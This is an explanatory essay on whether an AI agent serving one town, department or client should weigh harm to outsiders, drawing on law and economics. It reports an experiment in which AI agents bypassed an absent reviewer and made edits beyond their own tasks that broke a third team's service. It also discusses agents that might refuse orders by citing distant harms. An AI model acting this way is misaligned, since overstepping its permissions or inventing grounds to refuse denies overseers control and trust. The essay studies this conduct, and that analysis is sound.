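# Should an AI with a Local Mandate Weigh Harms Outside Its Jurisdiction?

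## What a local mandate is and which harms fall outside it

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by acting, for example by changing traffic signals, assigning hospital beds or sending offers to a seller, without a person approving every step. It usually acts on behalf of a particular person or body, called its *principal*. A *local mandate* is an instruction to serve the interests of one place, department or client. Following that instruction can still harm people outside it. Officials, managers and lawyers have long faced the same problem, and have handled it mostly by convention and case by case. With an AI agent, somebody has to settle it beforehand, because any objective the agent maximises gives such harm some weight, even if that weight is zero because its designers never thought about the harm and left it out.

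An *outsider* is anyone the agent affects but has no mandate to serve. Outsiders give the agent no instructions, but their interests may still count. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is Anthropic's statement of the values it wants its Claude models to have. It uses "principals" for those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act, and distinguishes them from people whose interests deserve weight, such as third parties in a conversation.

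*Outside harm* is a loss that the agent's action imposes on outsiders. Economists call it a negative externality, and pollution is their standard case. Helbling explains in *Externalities*, written for the International Monetary Fund, that a polluter decides how much to produce by looking at its own costs and profits, without counting the harm to the homeowner near the smokestack. The factory therefore produces more than it would if it had to count that harm. Effects across a boundary can also be good, as when one company's research helps others make discoveries. *Spillover* refers to both kinds of effect.

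### Place, department and client

Suppose a town council puts an agent in charge of its traffic signals and tells it to cut delay on the town's roads. The agent's mandate is limited to a place. It could cut delay there by holding cars at the town line, where they would queue on the next town's streets. Traffic engineers deliberately do something similar. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026) describes a method that lets fewer vehicles into a "protected region" once traffic there exceeds the density at which the network carries the most vehicles.

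The wording of a local mandate affects which harms fall outside it. If a resident on the way home sits in the queue outside the town line, an agent told to serve the town's *residents* has to count the lost time as a local harm, but an agent told to cut delay on the town's *roads* does not.

A local mandate can cover a single department, as when a hospital tells an agent to shorten waits in its emergency department. The agent sends patients up to the wards sooner, but the wards are short of nurses, so the patients wait there instead. This is *displacement*, which means moving a problem across the mandate's boundary instead of reducing it.

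The third kind of boundary separates a client from everyone else. An agent that negotiates the purchase of a used car serves the buyer, and the seller is an outsider. Askell and colleagues discuss this situation and want the model to be honest and considerate toward the other party without representing that party's interests in the negotiation. On that view, the seller's wellbeing limits how the agent may behave but is not a reason to offer a higher price.

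The three cases differ in who else can protect the outsider. The wards and the emergency department answer to the same hospital management, which can overrule either. The seller can refuse the deal. The neighbouring town has its own council, but that council has no authority over signals across the boundary, and there may be no body above both towns that takes an interest in them.

### Side effects and domesticity

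AI safety researchers approached this subject through *side effects*, which are changes an agent causes that its objective does not mention. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. A designer who foresees the vase can penalise breaking it, but nobody can list every such object. They argue that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so the agent may disrupt a great deal for a tiny gain on its task. They consider several remedies, including an *impact penalty*, which reduces the agent's reward when it changes the world, and a limited "budget" of impact.

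Amodei and colleagues add that avoiding side effects stands in for what people really care about, which is avoiding negative externalities. A side effect that everybody welcomes can be left alone. On this view, the size of a change matters less than whom it hurts, and an agent needs some account of other people's interests to tell a harmful change from a welcome one. In 2016, they thought practical systems were still a long way from that.

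Nick Bostrom had proposed a related idea, which he called *domesticity*, two years earlier in the book *Superintelligence*. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), by the philosopher John Danaher, quotes the central passage, in which designers motivate a system to "confine itself to acting on a small scale, within a narrow context". Bostrom reasoned that saying how a very capable AI should behave in the world at large would require settling every trade-off it could ever face, but that saying how it should behave in one situation might be feasible. The usual example is an oracle, a system that only answers questions. Danaher worries that the AI's idea of a small area of impact may not match ours, and that even the goal of answering correctly could give a system reason to acquire vast resources.

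A local mandate resembles domesticity but lacks its main protection. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 14* summarises domesticity as limiting the range of things the AI wants to interfere with. A local mandate limits only whose interests the agent serves, so a traffic-signal agent whose objective covers one town has no reason to leave the next town's roads alone. If holding cars there shortens delays at home, its objective favours doing so.

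### Physical harms and price harms

Some outside harm reaches people through physical or social effects, such as a queue, smoke, noise, or a drug market that moves a few streets over. In *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio* (2026), which tests learning methods on a network of 196 signalled intersections, each signal's reward covers only its own traffic, and other junctions affect that reward only through vehicles that spill onto adjacent roads. Other harm works only through prices and the movement of customers. If smoother traffic draws shoppers to the town's high street, shopkeepers in the next town lose sales, though nobody has blocked their road or touched their stock.

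The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) illustrates the difference with two cases. In the first, Sarah negligently damages Silas's car. In the second, she puts her own car up for sale, which lowers the price Silas can get for his by $1,000. Silas loses the same amount in both cases, but only the damage obliges Sarah to take account of him. Economists call the damage a technological externality and the lost resale value a pecuniary externality.

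The usual reason for treating losses through prices differently is that they have a matching gain. Silas's buyer saves what Silas loses on the sale. Shoppers who switch to the other high street do so because they prefer it, and the shops there gain the sales. By contrast, nobody gains the hour that someone loses in a queue. In a competitive market that works well, such price changes also steer goods and labour to where people value them most. Economists therefore do not count them as market failures, and a rule against imposing them would forbid most competition.

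The argument for leaving price effects out of the count has limits. Price effects matter when, roughly, people cannot insure themselves against everything that might happen, as Lee Hsien Loong and Richard Zeckhauser argue in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter When Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete* (1982). They also matter when a principal is large enough to move prices by its own choices, as a country that sets tariffs can be. Such a tariff can be a *beggar-thy-neighbour policy*, which helps one jurisdiction by means that make others worse off. The matching gain may also fall on the other side of the boundary from the loss, where it does little for the shopkeepers. Leaving out price effects still looks like a sensible default for an agent that serves a small town or a single household, but it is a poor one for an agent whose principal can move a market.

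### One town, three signal plans

Suppose the town's signal agent can choose among three plans. We measure the agent's effects in vehicle-hours (one vehicle delayed for one hour) against a *baseline* of one week under the present timings. All the effects are physical.

| Plan | Hours saved inside the town | Effect outside | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | costs 1,400 | 1,000 − 1,400*w* |
| B | 800 | costs 100 | 800 − 100*w* |
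| C | 600 | saves 200 | 600 + 200*w* |

The score is the local benefit plus *w* times the outside effect, where savings are positive and costs negative. The *outside weight*, *w*, is how much one unit of outsiders' welfare counts against one unit of local welfare. At 0 the agent ignores outsiders, and at 1 it counts them equally. The economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth used the same form in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). He imagined a party to a contract who maximises their own utility plus the other party's utility times a "coefficient of effective sympathy". Edgeworth thought such sympathy already existed in domestic contracts and might one day exist in political ones.

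Plan A beats plan B when 1,000 − 1,400*w* is greater than 800 − 100*w*, which holds when *w* is below 2/13, or about 0.15. Plan B beats plan C when 800 − 100*w* is greater than 600 + 200*w*, which holds when *w* is below 2/3. The agent therefore picks A below 2/13, B between 2/13 and 2/3, and C above 2/3. It is indifferent between A and B at 2/13, and between B and C at 2/3.

An agent will therefore give up plan A if it counts an outsider's hour as even a sixth of a resident's, as long as B and C are available. When everyone counts equally, A is worse than leaving the signals alone, since it loses 400 more hours than it saves. But if A were the only plan, an agent with *w* at one half would adopt it, because 1,000 minus 700 is still a gain by its own score.

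A *harm limit* caps the outside harm a plan may cause, however large its local benefits. Among the plans within the limit, the agent chooses the one that benefits the town most. A limit of zero rules out A and B and leaves C. A limit of 150 vehicle-hours also allows B, which the agent chooses because it benefits the town more than C. If plan A instead saved 3,000 hours inside the town, an agent that counts everyone equally would switch to it, for a net gain of 1,600 hours, but a limit of 150 would still rule it out.

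The figures are invented, but the conflict also occurs in simulations of real streets. Riehl, Künstler and colleagues (2026), in *Distributive Perimetral Queue Balancing Mechanisms*, modelled 46 signalled intersections in San Francisco's Financial District, using signals to restrict entry when a zone fills up. This raised average flow by about 13% and reduced total delay, but the average queue at the intersections grew by 5.7%, from 4.37 vehicles to 4.62. They then gave more green time to the entry points with longer queues and less to the others, without letting more cars in overall. Average queues were 8.25% shorter than under the plain version, and so shorter than with no entry control, while the gains in flow remained. An option like plan C, which is better on both sides of the boundary, can therefore exist but go unnoticed until somebody measures the queues at the edge. There is little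 evidence from outside simulation, as Riehl and colleagues know of only one city, Zürich, that has put even a preliminary version into practice.

Other signal controllers do have something like *w* in their objective. In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale Traffic Signal Control*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained one agent per junction and added the other junctions' rewards to each agent's own, multiplied by α for each step of distance. A signal with α at 0 is greedy, counting only its own junction's reward, while one with α at 1 counts every junction's equally. They used 0.75, so an adjacent junction's reward has a weight of 0.75 and that of a junction two steps away about 0.56. On a simulated network of 30 signalled junctions in Monaco, average delay at intersections was 23.5 seconds per vehicle, against 65.5 under a greedy controller. They suspect that greedy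 signals upstream had jammed the centre.

That is a large difference, but not all of it is due to α, because the trained agents also received information about their neighbours' recent behaviour and the greedy controller did not learn. All 30 signals share the goal of good traffic across the network, and Chu and colleagues discount distant junctions to make learning easier, so α is not a judgement about whose time matters. To set *w*, the town has to decide what it owes to people it does not govern, a question Chu and colleagues did not face.

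### Four answers

The agent can set *w* at zero, adopt plan A, and rely on the neighbouring council, the courts or a higher authority to deal with the 1,400 hours of outside harm. It can keep the harm under a fixed limit and do the best it can for the town within that limit. It can weigh the harm against local benefits, in which case any of the three plans may come out best, depending on the weight chosen. The last option is *escalation*, in which the agent reports the conflict, with the plans and their figures, to the council or to an authority that answers to both towns, and waits for a decision.

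An agent needs an estimate of outside harm, such as the 1,400 hours, to set a limit on that harm, weigh it or report it usefully. Somebody has to obtain that estimate from roads the town does not run. An agent that leaves outside harm to others can do without one.

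## The case for leaving outside harms to others

A town council might think a neighbour's hour matters as much as a resident's and still set its signal agent's outside weight, *w*, at zero, because somebody else is already looking after the neighbour. The agent would then adopt plan A if the law allows it. It would still obey laws that protect outsiders, but would add no protection of its own.

### Dividing up a general duty

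The political philosopher Robert Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, worked this idea out for nations. He assumes that everyone has the same general duties to everyone else, and asks how a state could still come to owe more to its own citizens. If all the bathers on a crowded beach rush in to save a struggling swimmer, they get in one another's way and several people may drown. So the beach appoints a lifeguard, who takes on everyone's duty to rescue. Hospital patients likewise do better with a doctor each than with a small share of every doctor's time. Goodin thinks national boundaries similarly assign each person a state that has to look after them.

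On this "assigned responsibility" model, a special duty gets all its moral force from the general duty behind it, so the general duty can override it in exceptional cases. If the lifeguard is bad at the job, the usual remedy is to appoint another one, and that decision belongs in another forum. Unless the lifeguard is clearly and grossly incompetent, the bathers should keep out of the way.

Part of Goodin's case is that nobody can take in enough information about a great many people at once. William Paley made a similar point in the eighteenth century, writing that people manage a neighbour's business "with less knowledge, conveniency, and success" than their own. *What's Special about the State?* (2011), a utilitarian article on duties to fellow citizens, cites the passage as a classic statement of the point.

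The town's signal agent has less reliable figures for delay outside the town than inside it. Its detectors count cars on the town's roads, but its figures for outside delay come from a model or from the neighbouring council, which has an interest in a high number. Suppose the agent weighs everyone's time equally and estimates that plan A would delay outsiders by 1,400 hours, when the true figure is 100. It therefore chooses plan C. Compared with plan A, residents lose 400 hours and outsiders gain 300, for a net loss of 100 hours.

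But an agent that leaves out outside harms is in effect estimating them at zero. If the 1,400 hours are real and the agent leaves them out, the two groups together end up 1,200 hours worse off than under plan C. Poor knowledge is a good reason not to make fine adjustments on outsiders' behalf, but a much weaker reason to ignore a large and obvious harm. Nor will many agents, each looking after its own side, necessarily produce a good overall result. National economies do so only under certain conditions, which the economist Anton Korinek has worked out.

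### Loyalty, and who answers to whom

The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, requires something close to *w* = 0. An agent owes the principal a duty of loyalty, so in matters it handles for the principal, it must act for the principal's benefit and not its own or a third party's. An estate agent selling a house may not accept a lower price because the buyer is short of money. The duty has limits, since a principal cannot authorise a crime, and an agent who wrongs a third party can be liable for it.

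Lawyers take loyalty further than most. A defence lawyer works for an acquittal without weighing the interests of the victim or the public, but may not lie to the court or help a client commit fraud. Goodin treats this as another assigned responsibility. An accused person does better with one advocate throughout than with a different attorney from a common pool at every hearing. But a trial also gives the other side an advocate and puts a judge above both, so the defence lawyer can leave the prosecution's case to the prosecutor. There is no such arrangement across a town line unless somebody sets one up.

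Loyalty also keeps it clear who is answerable for what. Residents can vote out a council whose traffic policy they dislike, and the council can replace an agent that fails to carry out the policy. Suppose the agent privately sets *w* at 0.2, a value nobody in either town chose. It adopts plan B and saves 800 hours inside the town instead of 1,000. The council sees a shortfall of 200 hours and cannot tell whether the agent performed badly or gave up those hours to benefit the other town.

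A more serious danger is that an agent allowed to override instructions because of outside harm could justify refusing almost any order, since almost any order hurts somebody somewhere. Faster roads, for example, attract more cars, whose exhaust drifts elsewhere. The agent's principal, who cannot check what happens far away, would struggle to dispute its reasons. An outsider who wanted to steer the agent would only have to persuade it that following an order would cause harm. If many towns used copies of the same agent, all the copies could make the same misjudgement.

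This seems the hardest argument to dismiss for giving outside harms no weight (*w* = 0), because it applies even to a well-meaning agent. But it is an objection only to an agent that picks its own weight. A council loses no control if it chooses a weight of 0.2 itself, writes it into the mandate and publishes it.

### Which effects a public agency must study

American environmental law has had to settle which effects a body with a limited mandate must consider. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which dates from 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of certain actions before deciding on them, but does not require any particular decision.

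One of the leading cases concerned Mexican trucks. In 1982 Congress barred Mexican carriers from getting permission to operate in the United States, but let the President lift the ban. In 2001 the President said he would lift it once new regulations were ready. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration proposed rules on applications and inspections. Congress then blocked any spending on Mexican carriers' applications until such rules were in force. The agency's environmental assessment left out the exhaust from the extra trucks.

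No truck could come until the agency issued its rules, so in one sense the rules would cause the pollution. In *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that this did not require the agency to study the pollution. The agency had to register any carrier that met the safety and financial requirements, and it could not overrule the President. NEPA calls for a "reasonably close causal relationship" between an action and an effect, and for studies that could be useful to the decision. The agency could not have acted on anything a study of the exhaust found. FindLaw's *The Supreme Court Decision to Let Mexican Trucks Roll* identifies the principal holding as Justice Clarence Thomas's statement that an agency with no authority to prevent an effect is not a "legally relevant" cause of it.

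Appeals courts disagreed about how far this reasoning went. According to the question before the U.S. Supreme Court in *Seven County Coalition v. Eagle County Colorado* (2024), five let a review stop where the agency's authority stopped, while two required it to cover any reasonably foreseeable impact. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil from Utah's Uinta Basin toward refineries on the Gulf Coast. The Surface Transportation Board, which has to approve new lines, had not analysed the extra drilling in the basin or the refining on the coast. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that it should have. The railway's whole purpose was to increase oil production, and the Board could refuse permission if the environmental harm outweighed the transport benefits.

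In May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0. As Kranz and Perls (2025) explain in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, distance alone does not exclude an effect from the review. Runoff that harms fish many miles downriver, or emissions that drift downwind and predictably pollute other areas, may still belong in the review because they come from the project itself. An agency need not study the effects of another project, such as an oil well, when that project is separate in time and place, or when it lies outside the agency's authority and a third party would decide whether to start it. Courts should defer to the agency on where to draw the line, and the agency may study more than the minimum. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by two colleagues, reached the same result through reasoning closer to that of the trucking case. In her view, the Board had no authority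 to reject the railway because of harm done by the products it would carry.

Under this distinction, the queue at the town's boundary is one of the signal agent's own effects, however far back it stretches. If faster roads lead a company to build a warehouse in the next county, the lorries that serve it belong to a separate project. This gives an agent with a narrow mandate a workable limit on how far it must look, and partly answers the worry about endless distant harms. It does not excuse ignorance of the queue. The trucking case doesn't either, because the signal agent can avoid the queue by choosing plan C.

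The 2025 ruling has drawn criticism even as a rule about what to study. Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* (2025) objects that the law on negligence and similar wrongs often does hold people responsible for what others foreseeably do next. For example, a landlord who refuses to repair a tenant's lock may be liable for a break-in. The commentary also warns of "segmentation", in which an agency splits one highway into several phases to avoid a review of the whole. The Court left some room to treat closely related projects as one, but did not make clear when. A company could also segment its work among AI agents, so that the harm falls outside each agent's task.

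### Helping outsiders and not hurting them

Recent experiments offer a different reason to keep an agent to its own task. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) put pairs of AI agents to work in shared code repositories. Each agent had its own task and could edit only its own files. To get the other agent's file changed, it had to ask a reviewer, a scripted program that approved only harmless changes. After two warm-up tasks, the reviewer became unavailable for the remaining ten. Nobody had told the agents to help each other, and they shared no reward, yet the agent that owned a file often made the change its partner needed, which Choudhury and colleagues call a favour.

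Some tasks contained a trap, where the obvious change would break a service belonging to an absent third team that could not object. There was always a safe way to make the change. Favours occurred in 58.8% of the runs, and 43.7% of those on trap tasks damaged the absent team's service. The models differed a great deal. The two figures in each cell below come from runs with safe warm-up tasks and runs where the warm-up tasks were also traps.

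| Model | Tasks with a favour | Trap-task favours that did harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 70.2%, 67.2% | 49.7%, 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.4%, 41.8% | 70.3%, 52.3% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 43.2%, 34.0% | 75.2%, 42.5% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5.5 | 29.0%, 29.2% | 0.0%, 1.4% |

In a follow-up with the GPT model, telling agents to edit only what their own task required cut favours from 86% of tasks to none. The helpers still completed all their own work, but their partners' success rate fell from 86% to zero because they could hardly ever finish without the favour. Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer worked much less well. Agents stopped asking each other directly, but file owners saw the requests in the shared channel and volunteered, so favours still occurred in 61% of tasks and did harm about as often as before.

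This is fairly good evidence that an agent should not take on other people's goals uninvited, but poor evidence that it should ignore harm to other people. The file owner took up its partner's goal and harmed the absent team, which was an outsider to both. When Choudhury and colleagues told the agents which edits had broken the absent team's tests, the share of trap-task favours that did harm fell from 43.9% to 20.7%, even though the agents did more favours than before.

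The study's formal argument for confining agents to their tasks assumes that edits within an agent's own task harm nobody. The argument doesn't cover Plan A, where the harm comes from changing the town's signals, which is the agent's task. The experiments also bear only indirectly on the danger of an agent defying its principal for the sake of distant victims, because none of them tested such an agent.

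Goodin's own examples rest on the same difference between helping and not hurting. Under the international law he surveys, a state owes no assistance to needy foreigners abroad unless a treaty requires it. But it may not harm them by damming a river upstream or letting a factory's fumes damage their property, though it may do both to its own citizens. His model obliges a state to "leave foreigners as we found them", and in that respect it protects foreigners more strictly than citizens.

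So under Goodin's argument, the town need not clear its neighbours' congestion, but it must not cause it. The agent could disregard the 200 hours that plan C saves outside the town, but not the 1,400 hours lost there under plan A. An agent with *w* at zero disregards both and depends on the law to forbid harms like plan A's.

### When nobody protects the outsider

Leaving outside harms to other authorities works only if those authorities exist, and they may not. In the railway case, both the majority and Sotomayor relied on other authorities to review the drilling and refining. Kranz and Perls point out that the Court offered no evidence that this would happen, and that Congress and the agencies may exempt more projects from review. Most federal environmental laws regulate one source and one pollutant at a time, so the combined burden on a neighbourhood can easily be no one's responsibility.

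Officials have already used the ruling to consider fewer distant effects. In June 2025 the Department of the Interior approved the expansion of a coal mine in Montana and said it did not have to analyse the burning of the coal, over which it had "no control". According to *NEPA's Shrinking Horizon*, the appeals court in Washington has abandoned its 2017 precedent, which required a study of the emissions from burning the gas that pipelines deliver.

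Goodin acknowledged that a state may press its own citizens' claims hard only on the presumption that everyone else has a protector too. If a person has no protector, or has one that cannot or will not protect them, everyone becomes responsible for them. For example, if a clerical error leaves a patient off every doctor's list, the whole staff becomes responsible for that patient. States that want to attend only to their own citizens must therefore make sure that everyone has a competent protector, just as bathers who want to swim undisturbed must appoint a lifeguard. Goodin concluded that, as the world stands, putting compatriots first is often, perhaps ordinarily, wrong. *What's Special about the State?* argues that "ordinarily" is too strong because states cannot function without some favouritism towards their citizens. On that view, states should change how much they favour their citizens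 and in what matters.

This fallback has a gap as guidance for a single agent. Goodin says that states collectively owe a refugee a home but that no particular state does, and each doctor in the hospital can likewise assume that a colleague will take the patient. The gap narrows when the harm comes from the agent's own plan, because that agent can prevent it by choosing another plan. Goodin similarly says that if only you can save a drowning swimmer, the general duty to rescue becomes yours. He also thinks it is wrong to press your own side's claims strongly in ways that disadvantage people who have no advocate, and that prohibition applies to each state separately.

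The fallback requires someone to find out whether anyone effectively protects outsiders, which is easier than measuring their losses. A council could list in advance the bodies it relies on, check what powers they have, and check again after a year.

A protector that acts slowly causes the same trouble gradually. Under plan A, the people inside and outside the town together lose 400 hours a week. If the neighbouring council needs ten weeks to notice the queues, trace the cause and obtain an order, they lose 4,000 hours, which no court can give back. The agent can also retime the signals far more often than a council meets.

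A defender of *w* = 0 can reply that the towns should build a better protector, perhaps a joint traffic board that can act within days. They can add that an agent that quietly makes up for the missing board removes the pressure to create one. This is a reasonable long-term policy, but it does little for the drivers in the queue, and the towns may never agree on a board.

The case is weaker for the town's agent than for the hospital's or the car buyer's, because the council next door can complain about the signals but cannot change them. If the agent leaves those 1,400 hours to others, in practice nobody will deal with them unless an authority above the two towns can quickly order a change.

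## The case for a fixed limit on harm to outsiders

A parent may pay for a daughter's piano lessons even if the money would do more good in another household, but may not steal the fees from the neighbours. Many people think about officials, lawyers and companies in the same way: they may favour their own side, but may not seriously harm others to benefit it. Applied to an AI agent, this view becomes a harm limit, a cap on the harm it may cause outsiders. Under a limit of 150 vehicle-hours, the town's signal agent gives up plan A for plan B. The council has to decide where the limit lies and how sure the agent must be that a plan would break it, but it doesn't have to decide what a neighbour's hour is worth. International lawyers have had to answer the same two questions about smoke that crosses borders.

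### Smoke over the border

The leading case began with a zinc and lead smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the US border. Its sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia River valley into Washington State. In 1935 Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for all damage before 1932, and the two governments gave the rest of the dispute to three arbitrators. According to InforMEA, an environmental law portal, the arbitrators awarded a further $78,000 in 1938 for damage between 1932 and 1937.

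The final decision in the *Trail smelter case* (1941), published by the United Nations, sets out what lawyers now call the no-harm rule. No state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that sends injurious fumes into another state. The rule applies only when the case is "of serious consequence" and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury.

The arbitrators knew of no earlier international case on air pollution, so they took both conditions from US Supreme Court decisions in disputes between American states. Georgia's suit over smelters in Tennessee suggests why a limit might suit neighbours better than weighing gains against losses. The Court said it did not have "quite the same freedom to balance the harm" as it would between two subjects of a single political power. Georgia could insist on clean air even if that did its own citizens more harm than good. By the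 same reasoning, a council that accepts a 1,400-hour loss next door because its own roads gain 3,000 hours is weighing gains against losses for people who never gave it that authority.

The Court was milder in practice. Its eventual order required one smelter only to make damage materially less likely, and the larger smelter settled with Georgia for annual compensation.

A Swiss case that the arbitrators cited offers one way to decide how much harm is too much. The canton of Soleure won an order against a shooting range in neighbouring Argovia that endangered Soleure's territory. Argovia then planned improvements, and the federal court agreed that shooting could resume once they were complete, although some risk would remain. The court held that ranges near a cantonal boundary need no more precautions than ranges in the interior. A town could borrow that standard. Its agent should not create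 a ten-minute queue at the town line if the town would not accept one in its own high street. But under this standard, a town that treats its own residents badly could treat outsiders just as badly.

### Turning the rule into a ceiling

The phrase "serious consequence" would have given the people running the furnaces little guidance. After three years of experiments with balloons, aircraft and gas recorders, the arbitrators set maximum hourly emissions, which ranged from zero to 11 tons of sulphur depending on the season, time of day, wind and turbulence. They also required further cuts based on readings from a recorder between the smelter and the border. If it showed at least 0.3 parts per million of sulphur dioxide for two consecutive 20-minute periods in the growing season, and the wind was unfavourable, the smelter had to cut emissions by four tons an hour, or stop completely if turbulence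 was bad. The signal agent similarly needs serious harm translated into something it can measure and control, such as the length of the queue at the town line.

A ceiling alone is flawed because it lets an agent ignore any harm below it. If the ceiling is 150 hours, the agent will choose a plan that saves the town 801 hours and takes 149 from outsiders over one that saves the town 800 and takes none. The Trail arbitrators dealt with this in two ways. They required the smelter to emit less than its ceilings allowed whenever prudent operation called for it. They also held that compensation was due for any damage fumes did in Washington, even if the smelter had kept to the ceilings, once the two governments had agreed how to settle claims. They rejected an American proposal for a preset payment each time the recorders showed too much gas, because they thought it would hamper the smelter unnecessarily.

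### Risk and proof

In a 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, traced the duty to prevent environmental harm back to the Trail award. The duty now covers any risk of *significant* harm to the environment, and the standard is *due diligence*. A state must use all the means reasonably available to it to prevent the harm, but it does not have to succeed. Those means include assessing risks beforehand, seeking scientific information, regulating private companies and, where necessary, consulting the states that might be harmed. The more likely and serious the harm, the more care a state owes, though the Court also considers what each state is capable of. The Court called the standard for climate change "stringent".

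A duty of this kind limits the risks a state takes, whereas the compensation rule at Trail depended on what the fumes did. An agent has to choose before it knows the outcome, so its limit must also apply to risks. Limiting expected harm may not be enough. Suppose a fourth plan has a one-in-ten chance each week of delaying outsiders by 1,400 hours and otherwise does them no harm. The expected harm is 140 hours, which is within a limit of 150, but in about one week in ten outsiders lose as much as they would under plan A. A council that wants to prevent such weeks also needs to limit the chance of a very bad outcome.

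The Court required much less proof than the Trail arbitrators had. It agreed with an earlier tribunal that a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". Applied to the signal agent, a demanding standard of proof would stop neighbours from blocking plans with exaggerated claims. But it would also give the agent more freedom when less was known about traffic on the roads outside, because harm there would be harder to prove.

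The lower standard seems better for an agent choosing among its own plans. The phrase "clear and convincing evidence" came from judges explaining when they would use an extraordinary power to restrain a state, but an agent that switches from plan A to plan B restrains nobody. If the forecast of harm is wrong, the town loses 200 hours.

### What the law asks of agents

A town's agent can be modeled on human agents as well as on states. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) compare the legal idea of an agent with the one used in computer science. Computer scientists usually consider only the agent and whoever programs or uses it, while agency law also considers the third parties with whom the agent does business. For instance, a seller needs to know that a buyer's agent is acting for someone else, and for whom, to decide whether to deal and whom to hold responsible in a dispute.

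Riedl and Desai find a second gap, which concerns loyalty. A shopping agent might choose a $450 offer over a $425 one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the seller. Riedl and Desai want developers to add loyalty and disclosure to the usual aims of honesty and harmlessness.

Disclosure helps the person selling a used car more than it helps the driver in the queue, who never deals with the agent. Strangers have to rely on the general law against harming people. Human agents obey that law partly because they can be fined or jailed, but Riedl and Desai point out that software cannot be punished in these ways.

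In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore propose building obedience to the law into the agent itself. The law would impose duties directly on AI agents, and developers would have to design agents used in high-stakes settings, especially government, to refuse illegal orders. The paper calls agents without that restraint "AI henchmen". Holding principals liable for what their agents do would also help, but immunity rules often shield governments and officials from such claims. The proposal no longer requires translating statutes into code, because current models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language.

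O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that it is more legitimate to align an agent with the law than with a set of values. This helps justify a legal limit on outside harm, because neither the council nor an AI company gets to choose it. But the law has gaps, and they tend to be at jurisdictional boundaries. Plan A is legal unless some law covers queues at a town line, and the councillors who might pass such a law are accountable to the residents who gain from the queue. Even an agent with *w* at zero obeys the law, so a harm limit makes a difference only where the law is missing or weak.

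American legislators have been working on liability for harm after it happens. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives are behind the draft, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. A separate proposal from Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

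A developer that has to pay for all the harm its agents do has a reason to prevent most of it. But unlike a ceiling, liability still allows a harmful plan if the developer decides the plan is worth paying for. The word "unintended" could also be hard to apply. If the agent cuts the town's delay as the council asked, but does so by creating the queue outside, a court would have to decide whether anybody intended the queue.

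### A contractor and the safety codes

Askell and colleagues' constitution for Anthropic's Claude models compares the model to a contractor who builds what clients want but does not violate the safety codes that protect other people. The comparison suits a fixed limit on harm well, because a contractor need not ask whether a house would do more good on another street but must follow the fire code however much the client pays.

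They also hold the model to a higher standard for what it does on its own judgement than for what a principal has told it to do. They treat harm the model does directly as generally worse than harm someone else freely does with its help. On this view, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more to blame than one who taught the burglar in a lockpicking class.

Plan A does badly on both counts. The agent sets the signals that hold the cars, so the harm is direct. If the council asked only for less delay, holding cars at the town line was also the agent's own idea. If the council had ordered plan A by name, it would have taken on more of the blame, leaving the agent with less. But the drivers outside would still lose the same 1,400 hours, so a limit meant to protect them should not rise just because the order was explicit.

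In the constitution, Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgement to rules, but they keep a short list of things the model must never do. They think firm rules make most sense when mistakes would be very harmful, when judgement may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model.

Manipulation is a concern for a town's agent, even though a few hours of traffic delay are not a catastrophe. If *w* is one half, the agent scores plan A at 300 and plan B at 750. A council that wanted plan A could get it by persuading the agent that the plan saves more than 1,450 hours in town. Under a limit of 150, no claim about local benefits would make any difference, and the council would have to dispute the 1,400 hours of delay outside the town. It could do that too, but people outside the town can check that figure on their own roads.

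### Gains that depend on somebody else's loss

The economist Dani Rodrik has proposed a narrower test for international rules. Under it, the rules would restrict only policies that are beggar-thy-neighbour in the strict sense, meaning that the gain at home depends on the loss abroad. Many ordinary policies have some effect abroad, and Rodrik wants to leave countries free to choose most of them.

The test depends on how each plan works. Suppose plan B retimes the lights so that traffic flows smoothly through the town. Cars then reach the next town's first junction in larger bunches, and drivers there lose 100 hours. Suppose plan A does the same and also holds cars at the town line. If the neighbours rebuilt their junction to cope with the bunches, the town would still save all 800 hours, so plan B passes. But if nobody had to wait at the line, those cars would be back on the town's streets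 and the extra 200 hours plan A saves would disappear. Plan A fails because of holding cars at the line, which saves the town 200 hours but makes outsiders lose 1,300.

The test needs neither a weight nor a threshold, and it identifies the gains that are hardest to defend to the people harmed by them. However, it ignores the size of the harm. Plan B would still pass if the neighbours lost 10,000 hours to the bunches. The Trail smelter would pass too, since it would have earned just as much had the wind carried its fumes over empty land. Rodrik doesn't claim that the test covers everything, since he treats the climate as a separate problem of a shared global resource. For an agent, the test works better alongside a ceiling than in place of one. The test would stop the agent from shifting even small amounts of the town's queues onto its neighbours, and the ceiling would prevent large harms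 that the town gains nothing from.

### Many small harms

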